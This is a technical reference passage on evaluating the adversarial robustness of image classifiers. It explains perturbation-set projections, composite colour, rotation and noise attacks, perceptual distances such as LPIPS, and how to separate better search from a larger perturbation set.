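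Clipping suits the $\ell_\infty$ norm because it affects only the pixels whose change exceeds the bound. With a bound of 8 levels, clipping turns changes of 13 and 4 levels into 8 and 4. Rescaling both changes by 8/13 would also satisfy the bound, but it would needlessly reduce the second to about 2.5. For the $\ell_2$ norm, rescaling gives the nearest allowed image. With a bound of 5, it turns a change of (6, 8), which has length 10, into (3, 4).

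The code checks the model's prediction only after the projection, because an image that fools the model at 113 may not fool it at 108. Every image the code returns lies in the original ball, so any new failures it finds are search gain.

Re-projection can waste part of the second attack's search. In the example, the second attack searches brightness values from 98 to 114, although the overall budget allows nothing above 108, and the module may undo the changes that made the attack work. This can be avoided with an attack function that takes two images, one to start from and one to measure distance from. The second attack then starts at 106 but searches from 92 to 108.

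### Splitting the budget into shares

The evaluator can instead divide the budget in advance, for example 3 levels for the first attack and 5 for the second. With this split, the evaluator should measure the second attack's change from the first attack's output. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so the total change never exceeds 8 levels and the chain needs no re-projection.

This restricts the search more than re-projection does. If the first attack raises a pixel by 3 levels but the second would work better by lowering it, the second attack can take it no lower than 2 levels below its original value, although the norm ball allows 8.

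When the two attacks use different norms, a run with a fixed split, such as half of each budget, searches only part of the interpolated set. The evaluator therefore has to try several splits, including each attack alone with its full budget, and count an image as broken if any run succeeds.

### Multi steepest descent for a union set

To search a union set, an evaluator can run one attack per norm and keep every success. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* introduces a single attack, multi steepest descent, that can switch norms at every step. From the current change $\delta^{(t)}$, it takes one candidate step $v_p$ for each norm $p$. The $\ell_\infty$ step moves every value by the same amount, the $\ell_2$ step follows the gradient, and the $\ell_1$ step puts everything on the value with the largest gradient. (In practice, the $\ell_1$ step covers 5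 to 20 values, because changing one at a time is slow.) The attack then projects each candidate onto the ball of its own norm and keeps the one with the highest loss:

$$\delta_p^{(t+1)}=\Pi_p\big(\delta^{(t)}+v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big),\qquad \delta^{(t+1)}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}} L\big(x+\delta_p^{(t+1)}\big)$$

Suppose an image has two values, the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.1, the $\ell_1$ budget is 0.15, and the current change is (0.1, 0.1). An $\ell_1$ step of 0.15 on the first value gives (0.25, 0.1), which is in the sum set but outside the union. Projection onto the $\ell_1$ ball subtracts 0.1 from each value and leaves (0.15, 0). If the attack instead takes an $\ell_\infty$ step that increases both values, clipping returns the change to (0.1, 0.1). Both results lie inside the union, and the attack continues from the one with the higher loss.

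The method was designed for adversarial training. A network trained with it on CIFAR-10 kept 47.0% accuracy on the union. A network trained on separate attacks in all three norms kept 40.6%, and one trained only on the most harmful of the three kept 34.9%. The budgets were 0.03 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$. These figures come from a broad suite of separate attacks, most with ten random restarts, on 1,000 test images.

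An evaluator should also run a separate attack for each norm, because multi steepest descent compares the norms only by the loss after the next step. It can reject a norm in which the loss rises slowly at first but would end up higher. The published algorithm returns only its last image, so the evaluator should save any earlier one that the model misclassifies.

### Measuring the change from the wrong image

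In a 2024 evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a chain of attacks far exceeded its norm bound. This defence combines a network's predictions from several layers and several noisy, resized copies of the image. The first version of the evaluation reported that repeated rounds of PGD had reduced the defence's accuracy to near zero.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced part of that result to a bug. Each round of PGD limited the change to 8 levels, but measured it from the previous round's output. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was 8 levels after one round, 15.8 after two, 23.6 after three and about 30.5 after four. The default of 20 rounds allowed a change of up to 160 levels, and one image from the attack had changed by 83.

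The evaluators acknowledged the mistake and published a corrected report with additional co-authors and attacks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, kept every final image within 8/255 and tested 100 images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 10.9% under the best of the new attacks. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 47.9% and 13.6%. These drops are search gain, so the defence was much weaker than its developers had claimed, although the near-zero figure was not valid evidence of that.

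Fort, who co-developed the defence, measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under correctly bounded attacks. He tested a stronger version of the model that combines all 54 layers of the network, so both results can be right.

An attack may temporarily leave the allowed norm ball if it returns before it finishes. One of the corrected attacks spends the first 30% of its steps in a ball with three times the allowed radius, the next 30% in one with twice the radius, and the last 40% in the allowed ball. The larger balls make it easier to find a promising direction. Only images from the last phase can count as successes.

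### The norm ball and the valid pixel range

An altered image must satisfy the norm budget and have valid pixel values, usually from 0 to 1. For $\ell_\infty$ budgets, both limits apply to each value separately, so clipping to one and then the other gives the nearest allowed image. For $\ell_1$ budgets, the two limits interact, so projecting onto one and then the other may not give the nearest allowed image.

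Earlier $\ell_1$ attacks projected the image onto the $\ell_1$ ball and then clipped it to the pixel range. Croce and Hein (2021) prove in *Mind the Box* that the result always stays within the $\ell_1$ budget and the pixel range but can leave much of the budget unused. Suppose the original values are (0.9, 0.5), the budget is 0.4, and a step has moved the image to (1.5, 0.9). Projection shrinks each change by 0.3, giving (1.2, 0.6), and clipping then gives (1.0, 0.6). The total change is 0.2, half the budget.

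Their exact projection takes into account that the first value can rise by only 0.1. It looks for a single amount $\lambda$ to subtract from every change such that the changes use up the budget after each is capped at the room available:

$$\sum_i \max\{0,\ \min\{|u_i-x_i|-\lambda,\ \gamma_i\}\}=\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the image after the step, and $\gamma_i$ is the distance from the original value $x_i$ to the end of the pixel range in the direction of the change. In the example, $\lambda=0.1$ and the result is (1.0, 0.8), which uses the whole budget. If the capped changes already fit within the budget, $\lambda$ is zero. The exact version takes about as long to compute as the ordinary projection.

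The older shortcut makes part of the perturbation set hard to reach, though it doesn't enlarge the set. In simulations by Croce and Hein, when a step changed fewer than 50 values, the exact projection ended on the edge of the ball, while the shortcut ended far inside it. The $\ell_1$ attack from Tramèr and Boneh changes 31 values per step on CIFAR-10, so it has this problem. Replacing the shortcut with the exact projection improved almost every attack Croce and Hein tried.

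They also re-tested the network trained with multi steepest descent. Its accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks was 53.0% in the original evaluation and 46.5% under their full set of new attacks. The new attacks differ in more than the projection, so the drop can't be attributed to the projection alone. The 47.0% reported for the union is probably too high as well, since accuracy under the union can't exceed accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks. The comparison isn't exact, because the network's accuracy on unaltered images also differed by one point between the two evaluations.

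For $\ell_2$ budgets, rescaling and then clipping also stays inside both limits but does not always find the nearest point. The effect is largest for $\ell_1$, whose usual budget is much larger.

Scaling the pixel values can shrink the set too. If a model's code divides every value by 0.25 before the first layer, an attack that applies a budget of 8/255 to the divided values can change the original values by only 2 brightness levels.

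### Rounding to stored pixel values

Attacks usually compute with fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole brightness levels. Rounding to those levels can undo a successful attack or push an image over the norm bound.

The AutoAttack documentation, in a copy hosted by Ecosyste.ms, lists results for $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 but marks some models for which the budget was 0.031. The second budget is slightly smaller, at 7.905 brightness levels. Stored images use whole levels, so an attack on them may change a value by at most 8 levels under the first budget and 7 under the second. If an attack raises a value from 100 to 107.9, the change is within 0.031, but saving the image rounds the value to 108, which exceeds the budget.

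Rounding matters more for norms that add up many small changes. It can move each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by half a level, which adds up to 0.11 to the $\ell_2$ norm, where the usual budget is 0.5, and up to 6.0 to the $\ell_1$ norm, where it is 12. Rounding each change towards zero avoids the problem, because no change then grows. The evaluator should round before computing the model's final prediction, and should state whether the threat model allows fractional values.

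### Recomputing every distance

None of these errors crashes the program, so the evaluator needs a check that doesn't rely on the attack code. After their bug, Zhang and colleagues had the attack save its final images to disk and used a separate script to test them against the original defence and data. The script should load the untouched images from the dataset, since a composite attack may have overwritten its own copy of $x$.

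For each returned image $x'$, the script computes $\delta=x'-x$, checks that all pixel values are valid, and tests whether $\delta$ belongs to the stated set. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon_\infty$ and an $\ell_1$ budget $\varepsilon_1$, the conditions are:

| Stated set | Condition |
|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ ball | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert\le\varepsilon_\infty$ |
| Union | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert\le\varepsilon_\infty$ or $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert\le\varepsilon_1$ |
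| Interpolated | $\dfrac{t}{\varepsilon_\infty}+\dfrac{1}{\varepsilon_1}\sum_i\max(\lvert\delta_i\rvert-t,\,0)\le 1$ for some $t\ge 0$ |
| Sum | $\sum_i\max(\lvert\delta_i\rvert-\varepsilon_\infty,\,0)\le\varepsilon_1$ |

In the third condition, $t$ is the largest change counted against the $\ell_\infty$ budget, and the rest counts against the $\ell_1$ budget. The script only needs to try $t=0$ and each value of $\lvert\delta_i\rvert$, because the left side is convex and piecewise linear in $t$, with breakpoints at those values. For the change (−0.175, −0.05, −0.05) from the linear example, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.25, $t=0.05$ gives $0.5+0.5=1$, so the change lies exactly on the edge of the interpolated set. Rounding error can put such a change slightly over the limit, so the script needs a small tolerance, which the evaluator should report.

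An image outside the set counts as a failure of the attack, even if the model misclassifies it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines the success rate this way, requiring both a wrong answer and a distance within the budget. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 unaltered images correctly, the attack returns 700 that fool it, and 50 of those exceed the budget. The attack has succeeded on 650 images, so measured robust accuracy is 35%. Dropping the 50 from the test set would wrongly give 300 out of 950, or 31.6%. The evaluator may project the 50 images back into the set and count any that still fool the model as successes.

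The membership check can't detect an attack that searches poorly, because the images such an attack returns still stay within the norm bound. Cinà and colleagues compared implementations of APGD, the self-adjusting PGD in AutoAttack. They scored each by how close it came, across a range of budgets, to the best result from all the attacks they ran. On CIFAR-10, one software library's implementation scored 90.9% and another's scored 26%. They attribute such gaps to details like the loss function and the number of restarts.

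## Bounding changes of colour, rotation and shape

Projection onto a norm ball doesn't suit changes of colour, rotation or shape, because even a mild change lies far outside the usual ball. Raising the brightness by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves each pixel by 51 levels out of 255, over six times the usual limit of 8. Clipping each change to 8 levels would leave a brightness shift of about 0.03 and undo most of the attack. Clipping a rotated image in the same way gives a picture that no rotation could produce. If the rotation changes a pixel at the edge of a dark object from 30 to 200, clipping returns it to 38, so the result is the original upright picture with faint traces of the rotated one.

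Raising the norm budget until it allows such changes doesn't work either. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* shows a photograph of a rose hip altered in four ways, each with an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 240 levels. Noise, motion blur and a change of saturation leave the rose hip recognisable, but the fourth change produces an image of another class. Any $\ell_\infty$ budget that allows the first three changes therefore also allows the fourth.

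An evaluator can restrict each operation's settings to an interval, limit the perceptual distance between the original and final images, or have people check that the final image still shows the original class. An evaluator can also combine these methods.

### An interval for each operation

Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, allow rotations of up to 7.5 degrees, shifts of up to 3.2 pixels and noise of up to 8 levels. They also allow a flow field, which lets each pixel take its value from a point up to 1.6 pixels away along each axis. Hsiung and colleagues also bound their composite attack with intervals. The code can enforce an interval by clipping the parameter, so a rotation of 9 degrees becomes one of 7.5 degrees.

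Intervals for different operations can't be compared directly. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 7.5 degrees moves its corners by about 2.2 pixels along one axis, which exceeds the flow budget of 1.6. The flow field therefore cannot reproduce every permitted rotation, although it looks like the more general operation.

In ReColorAdv, the colour-mapping attack by Laidlaw and Feizi, each of the red, green and blue values may change by up to 0.1, or about 25 levels. The attack can also work in CIELUV, a colour space that separates lightness from hue and in which equal distances look roughly equal to people, with a budget of 0.06 on each rescaled axis. Laidlaw and Feizi write that this allows a change of 3 units on the two colour axes, but their own rescaling formula gives 12. Anyone reproducing the attack has to check which value the code uses.

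Intervals limit each operation separately and do not determine how the combined result looks. Jordan and colleagues argue that if people overlook a small rotation on its own and faint noise on its own, they probably overlook both together. This is plausible for two faint changes, but less plausible as more operations are chained and each uses its full interval.

The attack should save its settings, because a script that checks its output usually can't recover the angle or the colour mapping from the final image. The script can then check that these settings fall within the intervals, apply the same operations to the original image and confirm that the result matches.

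### Two perceptual distances

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches at the same position in two images and averages the scores over the whole image. For patches $a$ and $b$ with mean brightness $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, the usual formula is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{ab}+c_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2}$$

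The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1, so papers often use $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ as a distance.

Suppose an attack brightens every pixel in a patch by 51 levels, raising the patch's mean from 100 to 151. The pattern stays the same, so the second factor is 1 and the score is about 0.92. A dark patch whose mean rises from 20 to 71 scores only 0.52, although the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change is 51 in both cases.

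Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), compares two images by their activations inside a neural network trained to recognise objects. At each position in each layer, the network produces a list of activations. LPIPS scales every list to length 1, takes the differences between the two images, and combines them over all positions and layers. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use this version:

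$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{\sum_{l}\frac{1}{w_l h_l}\sum_{i,j}\big\|\hat g_l(x)_{ij}-\hat g_l(x')_{ij}\big\|_2^2}$$

Here $\hat g_l(x)_{ij}$ is the scaled list at position $(i,j)$ of layer $l$, and $w_l$ and $h_l$ are the layer's width and height. Suppose a network has one layer with one position and two activations, which are (3, 4) for the original image and (4, 3) for the altered one. Scaling turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the distance is about 0.28.

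The original LPIPS also multiplies the activations by weights fitted to human judgements. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) omits the square root from the distance, which would turn 0.28 into 0.08. A bound such as "LPIPS at most 0.5" therefore defines a perturbation set only if the formula, the weights and the network are also specified.

LPIPS agrees with people more often than SSIM does. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, took 12,227 cases in which everyone asked agreed on which of two distorted images was closer to a reference. LPIPS with AlexNet made the same choice in 92.4% of cases. SSIM did so in 80.8%, hardly more than $\ell_2$ distance at 79.7%.

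### Combining spatial changes with noise

Jordan and colleagues combined a flow field with $\ell_\infty$ noise and optimised their settings jointly. They prove that if a picture has both a flat area and a strong edge, the combination can produce images that neither change can produce alone. For example, with a noise budget of 8 levels and a flow budget of 0.4 pixels, the flow field can raise an edge pixel by 40 levels if its neighbour is 100 levels brighter, which noise cannot do. In a flat area where neighbours differ by at most 2 levels, the flow field can change a pixel by at most 2, while noise can change it by 8. An image in which the edge pixel has risen by 40 and the flat one by 8 therefore requires both.

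They then varied the two budgets in attacks on a CIFAR-10 network trained on the combined attack. The table gives LPIPS as the paper prints it, multiplied by 1,000.

| Noise budget (levels) | Flow budget (pixels) | Accuracy | Average LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.09% | 2.83 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.30% | 5.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 28.20% | 2.67 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.81% | 2.63 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.74% | 4.13 |

Whether combining the noise and flow attacks increases perceptual distance (LPIPS) depends on their budgets. Adding a small flow budget to full noise lowered accuracy by 13 points and slightly lowered the average LPIPS. With both budgets in full, accuracy fell to 9.74%, but the average LPIPS was 46% higher than for noise alone. With half of each budget, the combination succeeded on fewer images than full flow, but its LPIPS was little more than half as high.

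An average LPIPS doesn't limit the LPIPS of any individual image. In the fourth row, some images may have a much higher LPIPS than noise alone would give them, and the attack may have needed those images to succeed. The permitted set in that row also contains the set in the first row, because the flow can be zero. The 13-point fall may therefore be an enlargement effect, even though the average LPIPS went down.

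Another experiment by Jordan and colleagues comes closer to a fixed perceptual limit. They removed both budgets and searched for the misclassified image with the smallest LPIPS distance from the original, attacking a network trained against noise. Both versions of the attack succeeded on every image tried. Noise alone needed an average LPIPS of 0.231, and noise with a flow field needed 0.158, or 32% less. The average $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ fell from 0.0383 to 0.0245. (Jordan and colleagues describe these images as far less distorted than those from the attacks with budgets. That fits the figures only if they are on the same multiplied scale as the table.)

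This difference comes from better search. Without a budget, noise can turn any image into any other, including every image that the flow field can produce, so both versions search the same set. The noise-only version failed to find the closer images. If every image needed exactly the average distance, then under an LPIPS budget of 0.2 on the same scale, the noise-only attack would give a robust accuracy of 100% and the combined attack would give the correct figure, 0%.

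### Combining a colour change with other attacks

ReColorAdv stores its colour mapping on a three-dimensional grid of colours and interpolates between the grid points. Laidlaw and Feizi combined it with noise of up to 8 levels and with StAdv, a flow-field attack like the one above. They optimised all the settings together for 300 steps. Some of their CIFAR-10 results are below. TRADES is a training method designed for pixel noise.

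| Network trained against | Colour alone | Noise alone | Flow alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50.6% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| Noise, by TRADES | 59.2% | 53.6% | 26.6% | 5.7% |
| All three | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 3.6% |

Laidlaw and Feizi highlight the 3.6% in the last row as the lowest accuracy they knew of for a network trained against the same attack it faced. It is little evidence of a benefit from combining attacks, since flow alone left 3.5%, and colour and flow without noise left 3.3%. The combination of all three can reproduce any of these attacks by setting the unused components to zero, so the robust accuracy over its set can't exceed 3.3% on the same test images. The measured 3.6% is higher because the search over this largest set was slightly worse than the search over colour and flow alone.

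The TRADES network gives better evidence, because its accuracy was 26.6% under the most harmful single attack and 5.7% under the combination. However, the fairest baseline would be an ensemble of the three attacks, which could reduce accuracy to well below 26.6%.

Running the combined attack for 300 steps instead of 100 cut the accuracy of the network trained against all three attacks from 8.8% to 3.6%. The perturbation set was the same, so the further drop came from a better search. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that combined attacks may need more steps because they have more settings to optimise.

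In their introduction, Laidlaw and Feizi write that combining ReColorAdv with other attacks makes it stronger "without increasing the perceptual difference" as measured by LPIPS. Their experiment supports a narrower claim. They measured LPIPS for colour changes combined with noise, at various budgets, and describe the outcome as "without much increase", with a decrease in some cases. At a given attack strength, some combination of the two had the lowest LPIPS. They did not measure LPIPS for the three-part attack behind the 3.6%.

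The combined attack is more efficient in that it causes more errors at the same average LPIPS, but its perturbation set is larger at the pixel level. In the red-green-blue version, a colour value can move by up to 33.5 levels, 25.5 through recolouring and 8 through noise. The TRADES network's 5.7% accuracy under the combined attack therefore doesn't show that its 53.6% accuracy under noise of up to 8 levels was too high. The 5.7% would count against a claim of robustness to every change within some LPIPS distance only if each successful image stayed within that distance.

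Comparing averages can mislead when the two attacks succeed on different images. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) therefore also compares perceptual distances on the images that both versions of an attack succeeded on. It treats a lower LPIPS as lower measured distortion and does not claim that people would fail to see the change.

### Using LPIPS as the limit

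An evaluator can make LPIPS the budget itself, so that $S(x)$ contains every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. A composite attack under this limit can use any operations in any order, as long as the final image passes. Laidlaw and colleagues introduced two attacks for such sets. Perceptual projected gradient descent works like PGD but chooses each step by its estimated effect on LPIPS. The Lagrangian perceptual attack adds a penalty to the loss $L$ when the image goes too far:

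$$\max_{x'}\; L(f(x'),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big)$$

The attack adjusts $\lambda$ to find an image that fools the model and meets the limit, then ends with a projection step. It can only approximate this projection because an LPIPS ball, unlike a norm ball, isn't convex. The evaluator should recompute $d(x,x')$ for every final image. A faster version, meant only for training, omits the projection, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that its images may exceed the limit.

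The same network must measure the distance for every model under test. Laidlaw and colleagues sometimes use the attacked model itself, which gives each model its own perturbation set, but they use AlexNet throughout for evaluation.

They also train models on images from the faster attack, a method they call perceptual adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their best model kept 27.8% accuracy against the most harmful of four attacks ($\ell_\infty$ noise, $\ell_2$ noise, StAdv and ReColorAdv), although its training included none of them. A model trained on the most harmful of the four for each image kept 21.4%. The perceptually trained model was less accurate on unaltered images, at 71.6% against 84.0% for the other model. Under the Lagrangian attack with an LPIPS budget of 0.5, the perceptually trained model kept 9.8% accuracy and the other kept 1.1%.

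To test whether LPIPS matches human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs of images. Participants saw an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether they were the same or different. The pairs came from seven attacks, each at three budgets. The share of "different" answers for an attack correlated strongly with its average LPIPS ($r=0.94$, using AlexNet). As a baseline, participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different.

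Researchers can use the study to choose intervals that make different operations about equally noticeable. But the correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so LPIPS may be less reliable for individual images. The participants also judged only whether they noticed a change, so the study doesn't show whether they would still have assigned the altered image to its original class.

### Attacks on the perceptual distance

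LPIPS relies on a neural network, and an attacker can fool that network too. Ghazanfari and colleagues searched for noise of at most 0.05 per pixel, about 13 levels, that made LPIPS as large as possible. Nearly all the test images ended up more than 0.5 from their originals, though the changes were hard to see. (They take 0.5 as the threshold of visibility from Laidlaw and colleagues, whose formula differs from the one they print, so the threshold may not carry over exactly.)

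Ghildyal and Liu tested whether small changes could reverse a metric's judgement of which of two distorted images was closer to a reference. They let PGD change each pixel by at most about 4 levels. When the metric had at first agreed with the unanimous human choice, its judgement flipped in 78% of cases for LPIPS with AlexNet, 54% for SSIM and 21% for DISTS, another learned distance. When LPIPS had at first disagreed with the human choice, its judgement flipped in 99% of cases.

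These attacks produce nearly identical images that are far apart in LPIPS distance. An LPIPS budget therefore excludes some changes that people would hardly notice, so robust accuracy within the budget can be higher than robust accuracy against all such changes. The opposite error is also a concern. If a plainly visible change has a small LPIPS distance, an attack that searches the LPIPS ball could exploit it. Neither experiment tests for this error directly.

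Several replacements for LPIPS resist these attacks better. *E-LPIPS* (2019) applies the same random geometric and colour transformation to both images, computes LPIPS, and averages over many such transformations. Ghazanfari and colleagues' R-LPIPS refits the weights of LPIPS by adversarial training. On one group of distortions, both LPIPS and R-LPIPS matched human choices about 83% of the time without an attack. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, R-LPIPS matched them 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.0% for LPIPS.

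Ghildyal and Liu also tested other metrics on images designed to fool LPIPS. An attack combining flow and noise flipped 26% of E-LPIPS's correct judgements, but only 8% of those made by a version of LPIPS designed to tolerate small shifts. An attack aimed directly at these metrics could flip more.

Changing the metric also changes the perturbation set. Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked two perceptually trained models with the Lagrangian attack. When they measured the budget of 0.5 in R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS, accuracy fell from 9.8% to 0.2% for one model and from 2.1% to 0.0% for the other. They conclude that stronger attacks easily break this defence. But R-LPIPS gives much smaller values than LPIPS for the same noise, so a budget of 0.5 may permit much larger changes. The published comparison can't rule out that the fall comes mostly from a larger perturbation set.

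### When a change alters the true class

Large perturbation budgets can make the original label wrong. A half-turn changes a handwritten 6 into a 9, and enough brightening turns any photograph white. If the perturbation set includes such images, a model's robust accuracy falls when it correctly answers "9" for the rotated digit.

A strict perceptual limit, which allows only changes that nobody can see, would keep an image's class the same. It would also exclude many noticeable changes that preserve the class, such as a strong colour cast. An evaluator who wants to include those changes needs a limit based on the class itself.

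*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* proposes one, called projected displacement. For each image $x$, it takes up to 50 training images $\tilde x$ from every other class and measures how far a change $\delta$ moves towards each of them:

$$d_{\mathrm{PD}}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\;\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{\tfrac12\|\tilde x-x\|_2},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde x-x}{\|\tilde x-x\|_2}$$

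A value of 1 means the change has gone halfway towards one of these images. The permitted set is convex, so an attack can project onto it exactly, as it can for the usual norms.

The paper tested projected displacement on 150 corruptions of ImageNet photographs, including blur, fog and compression, and compared these with changes that turn one photograph into a photograph of another class. A threshold on either projected displacement or DreamSim, a neural distance fitted to human judgements, could exclude the class changes and still admit most of the corruptions. No $\ell_\infty$ threshold could. However, replacing a whole photograph is a much cruder change than an attack would make, and a low projected displacement shows only that an image has not moved far towards the stored examples.

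The evaluator can check whether altered images still belong to their original class by asking people to classify them. The check should focus on images that fooled the model, because an attack may favour settings that make the class unclear. The evaluator should show each altered image without the original, so that people can't copy the answer from it, and should mix in some unaltered images, because people misclassify those too.

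Suppose a model classifies 1,000 unaltered images correctly and an attack fools it on 900 of them, but people no longer see the original class in 90 of those 900 altered images. The attack has 810 valid successes, so measured robust accuracy is 19%, not 10%. The other 90 images count as unbroken, just as they would if the changes exceeded a norm bound, although a further search may find changes that fool the model and preserve the class.

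## Separating better search from a larger set

An evaluator who knows the old and new perturbation sets can separate the effect of better search from that of a larger set by running both the earlier attack and the best available attack on each set.

### Two attacks on two sets

Suppose an earlier evaluation used 20 steps of PGD to search over noise of up to 8/255, and a new one allows a rotation of up to 10 degrees followed by the same noise. The old set of allowed perturbations, $S$, is contained in the new set, $T$, because the angle can be zero. The baseline attack A is the old PGD, which on $T$ starts from one random angle per image. The best attack B is AutoAttack, which on $T$ runs from each of the 20 most harmful angles. The accuracies below are invented.

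| Measured robust accuracy (invented) | Old set $S$ | New set $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline attack A | 52% | 45% |
| Best attack B | 48% | 30% |

The total fall, from A on $S$ to B on $T$, is 22 points. Adding and subtracting B's accuracy on $S$ splits it in two:

$$\mathrm{acc}_A(S)-\mathrm{acc}_B(T)=\big[\mathrm{acc}_A(S)-\mathrm{acc}_B(S)\big]+\big[\mathrm{acc}_B(S)-\mathrm{acc}_B(T)\big]$$

The first bracket is the search gain (4 points), and the second is the measured enlargement effect (18 points). This decomposition is this reference's own reasoning, not a published method. The earlier figure of 52% was therefore at least 4 points too high. The other 18 points come from enlarging the set, so they are not an error in that figure.

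The table also allows A on $T$ as the intermediate step, which attributes 7 points to the larger set and then 15 to better search. But those 15 points only show that A searched the rotated images poorly. An evaluator who wants to judge the old figure needs the result for B on $S$.

The second bracket is only an estimate of the true enlargement effect. Let $m_B(S)$ be the share of images for which $S$ contains a failure that B misses, so that $\mathrm{acc}_B(S)=\mathrm{RA}(S)+m_B(S)$. Then

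$$\mathrm{acc}_B(S)-\mathrm{acc}_B(T)=\big[\mathrm{RA}(S)-\mathrm{RA}(T)\big]+\big[m_B(S)-m_B(T)\big]$$

If the true robust accuracies were 47% and 20%, B would have missed failures for 1% of images on $S$ and 10% on $T$, and the true effect of enlarging the set would be 27 points, not 18. If B instead searched $S$ less effectively than $T$, the estimate would be too high. That error is more harmful when the old figure is in question, because it counts failures that the old set already contained as effects of the larger set.

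The evaluator should carry successes over from one cell to the next. An image that A breaks in $S$ also counts as broken for B, and an image broken in $S$ also counts as broken in $T$. Then neither bracket can be negative. If $T$ doesn't contain $S$, for example because a fog effect has a minimum strength, the evaluator can replace $T$ with their union.

### Controls

The search gain is valid only if every successful image that B returns on $S$ lies in $S$. For a norm ball, re-projection and a separate distance check ensure this. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) reports robust accuracy twice for a harder case, a classifier of sensor signals from a particle accelerator. The first figure comes directly from the attack software. For the second, the evaluators rebuild each candidate as a raw signal and count it as a successful attack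 only if it obeys the true threat model and changes the classifier's answer.

If B chains several attacks, the evaluator should also run each component alone from the original image and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds. When every component stays inside $S$, comparing the chain with this ensemble shows what chaining adds to running the attacks separately. When the components have different perturbation sets, the ensemble searches the union of those sets, which may be the set that the earlier claim was about.

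Random search on $T$ shows how hard the new failures are to find. In the invented example, the evaluator would replace B's 20 most harmful angles with 20 random ones and keep AutoAttack for the noise. If this left 32%, choosing the angles well would account for only 2 points, and harmful rotations would be easy to find by chance. If it left 44%, the new failures would be rare, and random search would have revealed only 4 of the 18 points. Random search suits settings with few dimensions, such as an angle or a hue. Random noise over thousands of pixel values rarely fools a model, even when some noise within the budget would.

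### Matching computation

An attack that runs for longer usually finds more failures, so a fair comparison of attack methods gives each the same computation. Equal computation matters less when checking whether an earlier robustness figure was too high, because a valid failure inside $S$ counts against that figure however long the search took, unless the threat model limits the attacker's computation.

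Attacks with the same number of steps can require different amounts of computation. The sequence that Mao and colleagues found for $\ell_\infty$ noise on CIFAR-10 takes 75 steps of a multi-targeted attack and 125 of an ordinary one. The multi-targeted attack repeats its 75 steps for each of nine wrong classes, so the sequence needs $75\times 9+125=800$ gradient evaluations, which matches their reported total.

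Cinà and colleagues wrap each model in code that counts both forward passes, which compute an answer, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. They count both because Square Attack uses no gradients, so counting gradients alone would record none of its computation. They also save the best altered image found within the budget, so an attack isn't penalized if its last step makes the image worse.

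Attacks that use additional models need a broader unit. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which concerns attacks on language models, counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. The count includes the FLOPs used by any model that proposes attacks or judges the responses. Unlike running time, it doesn't depend on the hardware or on how many inputs the software processes together.

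Even when two attacks use the same total computation, the result can depend on how each divides it between restarts and steps. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in methods that use language models to search for programs. It compared three strategies on five tasks, and their ranking changed with the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one starting point was best with forty. Attack evaluations should likewise compare A and B at several budgets and let the baseline use its best division between restarts and steps.

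### Mao and colleagues inside a fixed ball

In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Mao and colleagues, every attack stays inside the same $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255, so all the differences come from search. Their results for one adversarially trained model include two further baselines besides AutoAttack:

| Attack | Accuracy left | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Best single attack | 50.12% | 900 |
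| Ensemble of three attacks | 49.58% | 800 |
| AutoAttack | 49.25% | 4,850 |
| Searched sequence | 49.18% | 800 |

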